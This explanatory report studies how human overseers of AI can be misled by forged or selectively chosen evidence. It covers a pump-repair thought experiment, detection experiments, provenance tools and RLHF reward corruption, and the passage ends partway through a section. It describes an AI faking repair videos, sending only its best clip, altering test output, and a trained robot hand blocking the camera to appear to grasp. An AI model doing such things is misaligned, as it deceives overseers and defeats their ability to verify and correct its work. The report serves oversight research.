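# Human Oversight of AI When the Evidence Can Be Faked

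## What a human overseer relies on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people review what an AI system does, with the power to approve, correct or stop it. It has become more important with AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many actions instead of answering one question at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that meaningful oversight requires people to be able to monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that a person must be able to inspect evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. These interventions all depend on the evidence, because a person who wrongly believes that a job went well has no reason to make them.

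An overseer, the person who does this reviewing, seldom watches the work itself. The overseer relies instead on video, photographs, audio, screenshots, displayed logs and written reports. These are perceptual evidence, which the overseer judges by looking, listening or reading. AI software can now generate or alter any of them to show something that did not happen, and the result is called synthetic evidence. In many set-ups, the AI system under review also produces or handles these records. Reviewing outputs also has limits unrelated to forgery. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that such review does not reliably catch.

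### From a leaking pump to a decision

Suppose a maintenance robot has to replace a leaking pump seal in an unstaffed pumping station. An overseer in another city has a two-minute video of the work and must decide whether the robot finished the repair, because the next step is to restart the pump. Wrongly approving the repair would flood the room, while wrongly rejecting it would send a technician on a long, unnecessary drive.

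A video can mislead an overseer even when it accurately records the scene. The robot might wipe the water away but leave the cracked seal in place, or fit a perfect new seal to the identical pump next door. Both are forms of sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without making the world match them.

Next, a sensor or a program makes the record. The robot's arm may block the camera's view of the bolts, or the camera's clock may be a day fast, so last night's footage carries today's date. The software that saves the footage could also write frames that the camera never captured.

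While the file is stored and sent across a network, someone with access can swap it for an older clip, cut the thirty seconds in which the seal slipped, or repaint only the needle of a pressure gauge. Files also degrade without any deceit. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases from WITNESS, whose rapid-response group examines suspect media for journalists and human rights defenders. The analysts received one clip, of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran, as a recording of a monitor playing security-camera footage. Copying footage this way strips its metadata (details of time, place and device) and blurs the traces that detection software relies on.

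The overseer then relies on the screen, which is easy to overlook. A viewing program can play the wrong file, label it with the wrong pump number, or put a green tick beside a file that nobody checked. Well-meant edits can also mislead detection tools. In a legal case against protesters in Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI-made because an editor had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area.

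A person makes the final judgment and may mistake a synthetic clip for a real one. Researchers have begun to measure this error, for example in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which uses images of the kind people submit in legal disputes. An overseer may also reject real evidence and, for example, leave a working pump switched off. Wojciak and anlen report that people increasingly dismiss real footage as AI, and that showing footage is authentic is far harder than finding signs of manipulation.

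A fault at any point on this path carries through to the end. For example, if a camera was pointing at the wrong pump, the overseer sees footage of the wrong pump even if the file is perfectly protected on the network.

### Authentic, complete, and what it seems to mean

An overseer who asks whether a video shows that the robot fixed the pump is asking three questions, though overseers tend to treat them as one. The first is whether the video is authentic, meaning that it came from the stated camera at the stated time and hasn't been altered since. The second is whether it is complete, and the third is whether it means what it seems to mean.

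Whether a recording is authentic, whether it is complete and whether the repair was done well are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. An authentic clip of a robot's repair can omit the moment when the seal slipped. An authentic and complete recording can show a neat repair with a seal of the wrong size, which will fail within the hour. A robot that did the job properly but lost its footage might supply a fake video of the repair.

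A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was written, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. A log can have integrity and still lack the command that switched off an alarm, and the other entries may show no sign of the gap.

Other fields that depend on records also separate such properties. The records-management standard from ISO (2016), the international standards body, lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability separately. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) finds that AI raises two distinct problems in American courts. One is machine output that would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human expert offered it, where the question is whether the machine's conclusion is sound. The other is audiovisual evidence that is a hard-to-detect deepfake, where the question is whether a recording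 is what it purports to be. The law has not always separated the two questions clearly, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that an existing rule conflates authentication with reliability.

People can misjudge what records mean even when every record is genuine. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent through six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

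The passing checks were real, not forged, but participants took "passes these checks" to mean "does what the brief asks". They were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had resolved a defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 where they had not. A visible failure made participants more attentive, though perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. That last group had only six people, and these were laboratory exercises with planted bugs, so the exact rates will not transfer to professional reviewers. Self-rated advanced programmers did better, resolving 57%, but there were only seven of them.

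### What a convincing video is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, for the pump:

odds after the video = odds before the video × P(convincing video | repair finished) ÷ P(convincing video | repair not finished)

The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures the full strength of the evidence.

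Suppose the robot finishes 80% of its repairs, so the overseer starts with a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, that a repair is finished. Suppose also that a finished repair always yields convincing video, which makes the top of the fraction 1. The bottom, *f*, is the probability that an unfinished repair still yields convincing video. After the overseer sees convincing video, the odds are 4/*f* to 1, and the probability that the robot finished is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2*f*).

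| *f* | Odds after a convincing video | Probability that the robot finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 to 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 40 to 1 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

At *f* = 1, watching the two-minute video doesn't change how certain the overseer is. If restarting the pump requires 95% certainty, *f* can be no higher than about 0.21.

The clip could be identical in every row. The rows differ in what the overseer would have received if the robot had failed, which the clip can't show. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases its account of AI-generated false positives in science on this point. Its example is software that uses a brain scan to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. The same reconstruction can be tested in two ways. If the test is whether it looks realistic, genuine reconstructions might pass with probability 0.95 and spurious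 ones with 0.90, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the test is to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.01, a ratio of 90.

Sharpening the video of the pump does not help. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that once the camera has made its recording, later processing cannot add information about the target and can at best avoid losing some. This applies to upscaling the clip and to having a language model write a confident summary of it.

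Authentic evidence is weaker when the robot selects what to send. Suppose each clip of a failed repair has a 10% chance of looking fine, and the robot films twenty independent clips and sends the best one without the other nineteen. The chance that at least one looks fine is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, and the overseer's probability that the repair worked drops from 0.976 to 0.82.

A second camera helps only if it can fail independently of the first. With *f* = 0.5 for each of two independent cameras, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If one program writes both files and would fake both or neither, the odds stay at 8 to 1.

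Researchers disagree about how far generative AI has raised *f*. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), which drew on conversations with Don Fallis and other philosophers, reported that people trusted video partly because faking it took time and money. Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers, which in this report's terms is a rise in *f*. Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that trust in recordings also rests on social norms, and that the long history of doctored photographs makes the threat less new than it sounds. *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, another reply to Fallis, allows that false positives may increase while the overall threat stays small.

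Both replies are persuasive for recordings in general, since most people who film things have no wish to deceive. They are weaker for a robot that films its own work. A norm against forgery restrains a person with a reputation to lose, but it is unclear what would restrain a system whose training or instructions reward approval. For the overseer, *f* is a property of the particular robot, camera and software. It may be tiny, but the overseer needs a reason to think so other than the realism of the video.

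### Evidence the overseer can recheck

Recheckable evidence is evidence whose validity a person can test from its content alone, so the overseer does not need to trust whoever produced it. A formal proof is the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof.

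Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for both. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement without a proof, and the untrusted party submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. It confirms that the solution's statement exactly matches the one in the challenge file, including the definitions it uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it checks the proof with several independently written kernels because, according to a presentation from Lean (2026), disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

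That pushes *f* very close to zero, assuming that the logic is sound, the sandbox holds, and no bug affects every checker at once. According to the manual, there is also a different kind of limit. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one anyone intended.

A software test can be rechecked in a weaker sense. If a coding agent sends a screenshot of a passing test run, the overseer has to trust that the agent is honest. If the overseer takes the code and reruns the test on a machine they control, the result depends on how good the test is instead. The machine matters because the agent may be able to change what the test prints on its own machine.

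The pump video has no equivalent check, because no calculation on the pixels can settle whether a seal went into a housing last Tuesday. The overseer can send someone to pressure-test the pump, but that is a new observation of the pump and doesn't change how doubtful the video is. Most evidence about events in the world is likewise only as reliable as its source.

Scalable oversight is the study of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges between them. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes formal proof in Lean as another such method for complex arguments, with the verifier checking the answer and the person still responsible for checking the question.

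### Tying evidence to its source

When the source of evidence matters most, the overseer needs a way to identify it. Overseers do this mainly with four tools from computer security.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a US government standard, requires a hash function to make it infeasible to construct a file that matches a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different files with the same hash. If the overseer has a trustworthy copy of the hash from when the camera closed the file, a matching hash today shows the file's integrity but not who made it.

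A digital signature adds evidence of who signed a file. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software typically hashes the file and uses the private key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but that could be a thief who copied the key.

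A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted party called a certification authority, that a given public key belongs to a given owner. NIST observes that without this link between key and owner, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and pass it off as one signed by the US president. Content Credentials, the main open standard for attaching signed provenance (a file's recorded origin and later changes) to media, use signatures with certificates in this way.

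Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running and in what state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester, here the robot's camera unit, produces signed measurements of its own software. A verifier compares them with reference values for approved software. A relying party, here the overseer or the overseer's computer, uses the result to decide what to accept. The measurements can form a chain that begins with code in read-only memory, with each layer of software measuring the next before starting it, so that a program does not have to measure itself.

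For the pump, attestation could show that the camera unit was running the approved recording program and not one that generates its own frames. Birkholz and colleagues speak of a system in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The qualification matters because the approved program, on approved hardware with a valid signature and certificate, will still record and sign footage of a pump that has a cracked seal but has been wiped down.

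## How well people and software tell real evidence from synthetic

In the pump example, *f* was the chance that the overseer would receive a convincing video even though the repair was unfinished. If the video is forged, *f* depends on how often a robot that failed would make a fake and how often the overseer would accept it. Of these two rates, detection experiments measure only the second. Researchers show people or software a mixture of real and synthetic media and count how often they mistake fakes for real media and real media for fakes.

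### People and models on the same photographs

*Can You Trust What You See?* is the experiment closest to an overseer's work, because its pictures show objects and damage, while most earlier studies used faces. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as cracked screens, dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph in detail, and six image generators each made a new picture from each description, for a total of 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The researchers kept the first picture each time rather than picking the best.

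The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each judged 20 pictures, ten real and ten synthetic, knowing that some might be AI-generated. They could not zoom in. They could answer "unsure", and did so about 5% of the time. Excluding those answers, they were right 64.8% of the time, missing 34.6% of the fakes and rejecting 35.8% of the real photographs. They caught 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

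Real receipts fared worst, with participants rejecting 51.3% of them. They cited creases, warping and uneven text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. People could easily reject genuine footage from a dirty, badly lit pumping station for similar reasons.

The researchers gave the same 1,400 pictures to four multimodal models, which are language models that also take images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. None labeled a real photograph synthetic, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. In effect, they classified a picture as real unless they found a clear flaw in it. One fake showed burnt toast served beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models classified it as real with high confidence.

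The models can separate fakes from real photographs better than their verdicts alone suggest. When the researchers used each verdict and its stated confidence to rank the pictures by how likely they were to be fake, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A lower threshold for calling a picture fake would catch more fakes, but it would probably also cause the first errors on real photographs.

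Three specialised detectors did worse still, catching 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. They date from 2020 to 2023, well before the generators, so their results are weak evidence about the best detectors now on sale. The models and generators in the study are from late 2025 or early 2026, and the exact rates will already have changed.

When four models all judge a picture to be real, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, because they often miss the same fakes. In the experiment, 38.8% of the fakes went undetected by all four models, compared with about 10% (0.56⁴) if their mistakes had been independent. Much of the gap arises because the same generators are hard for every model. Even if the models had erred independently on each generator's pictures, their individual detection rates imply that all four would have missed about 29% of the fakes.

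People's mistakes overlap less with the models'. The majority of people were right and the majority of models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, the reverse was true on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on another 15.2%. The last figure covers both weak and strong generators, and a forger has no reason to use a weak one.

### Video, portraits and a crowd

People also struggle to tell real video from synthetic video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of about ten seconds each, half of them real. Viewers spotted 79% of the synthetic clips that software had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which software had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a text description alone. They accepted real footage as real 64% of the time, but real landscapes only about 48% of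 the time.

People's accuracy at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones has ranged from near chance to quite good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% on pictures of men and women. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2%. The way each study chose its fakes probably explains much of the difference. Pavão ran each prompt several times in the generator Midjourney and kept the most realistic result. Kim and Kim used two other generators, and participants who said they had relied on skin and surface texture did somewhat better. Two thirds of the pictures in Kim and Kim's pool were also synthetic, so a participant who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Pavão's harder test better indicates how people would do against a forger who can discard failures before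 sending anything.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* imitated scrolling through a news feed. Its 1,276 participants judged whether images, audio and video were authentic or synthetic, and were right 51.2% of the time. They correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the items with synthetic content. People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than people who had never come across it.

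These participants all worked alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge pictures and videos together. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes a score summarising the members' opinions. For the 285 posts with both a confirmed answer and a score, the group was right 72.3% of the time. That is better than most of the individual results, though calling every post real would have been right 58% of the time. The group missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated posts and mistook 55 of the 166 real ones for AI-generated.

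### Sensitivity and suspicion

Accuracy mixes up two things. Sensitivity is how well a viewer can tell real from synthetic, and response bias is how readily the viewer says "fake". Someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake and has no sensitivity at all. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of fakes called fake) − *z*(share of real items called fake)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. With equal numbers of real and fake items, a viewer with no bias and a *d*′ of 1 would be right 69% of the time. The pooled results of five of the studies give these values:

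| Study | Real items accepted | Fakes caught | *d*′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | 64.2% | 65.4% | 0.76 | almost none |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 64% | 57% | 0.53 | slightly towards "real" |
| Pavão | 55.8% | 51.8% | 0.19 | slightly towards "real" |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 64.6% | 38.8% | 0.09 | towards "real" |
| Elmas (group verdicts) | 66.9% | 79.8% | 1.27 | towards "fake" |

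Three of the studies found nearly the same acceptance rate for real items, around 64%, but very different detection rates for fakes, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

People could tell Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes from real photographs slightly better than chance (a *d*′ of about 0.33), since they called 48.5% of the fakes fake but only 35.8% of the real photographs. *Can You Trust What You See?* nevertheless describes them as no better than chance on the two strongest generators, of which this is one. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "AI" for about 47% of all clips, when half were AI-made. They were overly suspicious only of real landscapes, so the data do not support the general bias towards assuming that clips are AI-made that the study reports.

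Telling overseers to be more suspicious changes their bias but may not improve their sensitivity. If the lay viewers with a *d*′ of 0.76 became suspicious enough to catch 90% of the fakes, the bell-curve model implies that they would also reject about 70% of the real photographs. In the pump example, technicians would regularly have to drive out to inspect finished repairs.

Elmas found such a shift on the Reddit forum, where the odds of the group calling a real post AI rose by about 16% a month. The group seems to have got better at catching AI posts at a similar pace, and its overall accuracy did not clearly change. The group rejected eight of the 23 real videos in the sample as AI.

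### What it means to pass a check

Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and runs them all through a model that performs like the average of the four. It catches 5.9% of the fakes, or about six, and raises no false alarms. The 900 real photographs pass, and so do 94.1 fakes:

P(fake | passed) = 94.1 ÷ (900 + 94.1) = 9.5%

Before the check, each photograph had a 10% chance of being fake. Passing the check barely changed that chance, even though the software never flagged a real photograph as fake.

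Lay viewers would accept about 578 real photographs and 51.5 fakes, so 8.2% of the pictures they accepted would be fake, slightly lower than the model's share. But they would also reject 322 real photographs and 48.5 fakes, so only 13% of their rejections would be correct.

The model had no false alarms in the experiment, but the test included only 200 real photographs, too few to treat a positive result as conclusive. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% could plausibly produce none in 200. At 1.5%, the model would flag 13 or 14 real photographs along with its six fakes, so about 70% of the flagged pictures would be real. An organisation that plans to discipline someone or shut down a system because of a flag needs a much larger test on its own authentic material.

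The answer also depends heavily on how many fakes there were to begin with. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If half of the overseer's photographs were fake, one that passed the model's check would still have a 48.5% chance of being fake. If 1% were fake, the chance would be 0.94%. Farid's estimate doesn't cover maintenance robots, and an overseer will seldom know the share of fakes for a particular system. That share can also change, since whoever makes the fakes has a reason to make more if they win approval.

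### The liar's dividend

Uncertainty about forgery also helps people deny genuine evidence. If real footage shows a contractor's robot cracking the pump housing, the contractor can claim the footage is a deepfake, and the overseer may have no quick way to refute the claim. The law scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability, or doubt, that remains about a genuine recording. By that definition, the dividend is 9.5% for a real photograph that passed the check in the first example. Denials become more credible as people come to believe that fabrication is more common.

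*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the main experimental test of whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. It covers five surveys with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a real scandal about one of four politicians, and some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version of the response stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. In the two surveys that compared text with video, both versions raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the scandal was reported in text. In the first survey, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

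The denials mostly failed to raise support when the scandal was on video. Only the version that blamed opponents raised support, by 0.14 standard deviations in a survey just after the 2022 American elections, and it had no significant effect in the same experiment in 2021. The denials did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and they generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some supporters may simply have wanted a reason to stay loyal.

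This is good evidence that video was still hard to deny in 2021 and 2022, but it is less reassuring now. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the 2021 survey to 8% in the 2022 survey, and both surveys came before text-to-video clips as realistic as those that Sarfraz and colleagues tested. The comparison between text and video was also slightly uneven, as Schiff and colleagues acknowledge, because in the video version the politician had to claim that someone had made a deepfake. The results for text may matter more for AI oversight, where much of the evidence consists of logs and written reports.

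A denial can also help the person who makes it without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander at the International Criminal Court, who might claim that someone cloned the audio of an unlawful order. That claim can have procedural value even if the judges reject it. An operator who wants to keep a faulty robot running might likewise need only to dispute the footage for a few weeks.

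*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) extends the concern to AI agents that retrieve footage, transcribe calls and compile timelines of incidents. Anyone implicated by such a timeline can dismiss both the recordings and the agent's report on them. Organisations may respond by collecting and keeping more data to prove authenticity later. That reduces privacy, since people may have to hand over raw sensor feeds or location records to defend a genuine clip.

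### What recordings were worth before

Whether all this amounts to a crisis depends partly on why people trusted recordings in the first place. Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. In the extreme case, he told Axios, videos and photographs would be no better as evidence than a drawing. *Real Fakes*, which takes up his proposal, adds that fakes can undermine knowledge even when people's beliefs remain true. For example, an overseer is right only by luck if they approve a sound repair because of a video that would have looked the same had the repair been faulty.

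In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) thinks that the greater danger is losing trust in real recordings. She argues that recordings support human testimony in two ways. They correct it afterwards, as when a 1972 tape showed that President Nixon's denials about Watergate were false. They also make people testify more carefully, because anyone describing a public event knows that a recording of it may turn up. Rini considers this second effect more important, and it works even when no recording exists.

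Rini expects repeated public disputes over recordings to wear this support away. Watching a video has been rather like seeing the event, but it would become more like hearing about the event from whoever supplied the file. A recording could then no longer settle a disagreement between witnesses, because it would be one more piece of testimony. An obvious objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for over a century without any such collapse. Rini replies partly that moving pictures have a stronger hold on people than still ones. She also points out that someone who doubts a recording can normally ask for a second one to back it up, and machine learning makes it much easier for a forger to supply one.

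Habgood-Coote compares watching a video to reading a thermometer. Someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, and on the rules that kept them careful, usually without knowing who any of them were. He disputes that watching a video was ever like seeing for oneself, or that it depended only on the honesty of whoever held the camera. On his account, deceptive deepfakes show that some people are breaking the rules of recording, which makes videos less reliable but does not make them a different kind of evidence. He also suggests that society may never have needed a single foundation for testimony, since people can check different sources against one another.

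The growing suspicion on r/RealOrAI is the kind of change Rini predicted, although people who join a forum for spotting fakes are not typical. But Schiff and colleagues found that false denials left trust in the media largely intact, which fits Habgood-Coote's view better.

For an overseer, the thermometer comparison is probably more useful, because it draws attention to who built, installed and can alter the camera. It also shows that Rini's description fits when the robot controls its own camera and files, since the video is then close to being the robot's own testimony. In that case, the video can't be used to check the robot's written report, and the prospect of being recorded gives the robot no reason to report accurately.

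Rini mentions the journalist Max Holland's theory that a genuine but incomplete recording misled the official inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination. In Holland's account, the inquiry assumed that Abraham Zapruder's film covered the whole shooting, when the first shot came before Zapruder started filming. Fitting all three shots into the film's short running time then produced contradictions.

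### From lay viewers to trained overseers

None of these experiments tested professional overseers of AI systems. An engineer who reviews pump repairs every day knows what a correctly seated seal looks like and can compare a video with the work order, the parts list and last month's inspection. *Can You Trust What You See?* deliberately left out such context, and its results are a baseline for the general public. The participant who rejected the burnt toast used everyday knowledge of how people behave, and an expert has far more knowledge to draw on.

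Context helps only if people use it well. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions in Sudan to an AI-generated recording of General al-Burhan. Most commenters distrusted the recording, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. The rest mainly reflected who had posted the recording and whether it suited the commenter's politics. The commenters reached the right conclusion, but the same habits would have led them to reject an authentic recording from the same source. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, similarly argues that technical quality is not necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable. An overseer who already trusts a robot may therefore accept a mediocre fake.

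Extra time seems to help only up to a point. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average and did better when they looked longer, with the improvement appearing at around 15 seconds. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, to 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. These findings are compatible, because a few more seconds may be enough to notice a visible flaw, while people who are still looking after a minute are mostly looking at pictures they cannot identify as real or synthetic.

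Practice without feedback does little to help people spot fakes. Accuracy did not improve over a session of 20 pictures in *Can You Trust What You See?*, and Pavão's participants barely improved when they repeated the test. Kim and Kim note that lists of warning signs may offer little benefit, while training with feedback can help under some conditions. A person overseeing a robot may rarely get such feedback, because no one tells them when a fake has fooled them.

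The most promising skill may be tracing a picture to its source rather than examining the picture itself. On r/RealOrAI, only 4% of the comments that gave reasons tried to do this, but this kind of evidence was about four times as prominent in the summaries of the group's reasoning. *As Good as a Coin Toss* did not let participants check sources. An overseer who can check them, or ask for the original file, has an advantage that none of the laboratory scores reflect.

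Other differences between these tests and real oversight favour the forger. Most of the synthetic pictures in the tests were whole scenes generated from general descriptions. A robot at the pump would already have real footage of the right room in the right light, and might need to alter only the reading on a gauge. The closest test used clips in which software had extended real footage, and viewers caught only about half of those. The participants also expected fakes, whereas an overseer who has approved 500 genuine repairs in a row may have stopped looking for them. The experiments did not include displayed logs, in which a false line of text can look exactly like a true one.

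## Training an AI on how its results look

An overseer who mistakenly approves a repair puts one faulty pump back into service. If developers also use the overseer's approvals to train the robot, the mistake makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever earned the approval. Training can therefore raise *f*, the chance that an unfinished repair yields a convincing video.

### The hand in front of the object

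A well-known early case involved a simulated robot hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's preferences instead of a goal written in code, an approach now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function, which scores behaviour, to the person's choices. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the cycle repeats with new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and the fitted function scored the rest.

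OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it had a grip. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

The hand could end up there without the agent having any notion of a camera or a viewer. Some of its early random movements presumably covered the object. From the camera's angle these looked like grasps, so people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more frequent. A hand is also more likely to cover an object by accident than to grip it. Training rewards a clip equally whether or not the agent represents the idea of fooling someone, so selection on appearances is enough to produce the behaviour.

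### When the reward may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in a general form that covers faulty sensors, software bugs and deceived supervisors alike. The agent moves between states, and each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent never receives the true reward directly. It receives

observed reward in *s* = *C*ₛ(true reward in *s*)

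where *C*ₛ, the corruption function, can distort the reward differently in each state. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C*ₛ turns any true reward into 1. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much true reward the agent misses compared with an agent that knows from the start which world it is in.

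Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which each true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption function is flipped to match. The observed rewards are identical in both worlds, so the agent behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The house robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes could equally be the false one, and the robot can't tell which from the rewards it observes.

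The theorem is about the worst case, and real corruption is rarely so arbitrary. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the favourable assumptions that only a few states are corrupt, the agent can move freely, and high true rewards are common. They still construct cases where an agent does almost as badly as possible, even if it treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that optimises less strongly, by picking at random among states with high observed reward instead of heading for the highest, may do better if genuine high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones.

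The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a false high score. This changes if it can also get feedback about a state from other states. Suppose the house robot can stand in the kitchen or the shower, each truly worth 0 or 1, and at most one room distorts the signal. If the robot receives a 0 in the kitchen and a 1 in the shower, then in ordinary reinforcement learning it can't tell whether both values are right, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1.

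Now suppose that in each room the robot receives a report on both rooms, and both reports give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. For those values to be wrong, both rooms would have to distort the signal, which the assumption rules out. The robot therefore knows the true values. If the reports disagreed, it would know that one was wrong but not which one. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. In the second case, the value reported by the majority is always correct.

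This proof assumes that the distortion depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes. That assumption fits a short-circuited sensor, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken human evaluations probably need different ones. For instance, if ten reviewers watch the same forged clip of the pump, their votes all contain the same error.

### What the rater believes and what happened

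Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from what a human rater can see. The agent observes everything relevant, while the rater sees only a record, such as a log. Several different runs of the agent could have produced the same record. The true return of a run is its total reward. The believed return is the average true return of the runs that the rater thinks might lie behind the record:

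believed return = Σ P(run | record) × true return of that run

The rater is more likely to prefer whichever of two records has the higher believed return, and this preference becomes more likely as the difference grows. Lang and colleagues call this model optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those it predicts. They show that if a given run always produces the same record, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average believed return. That policy may not have the highest true return.

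They split the rater's mistakes into overestimation and underestimation, both averaged over the runs that a policy produces. By definition,

believed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

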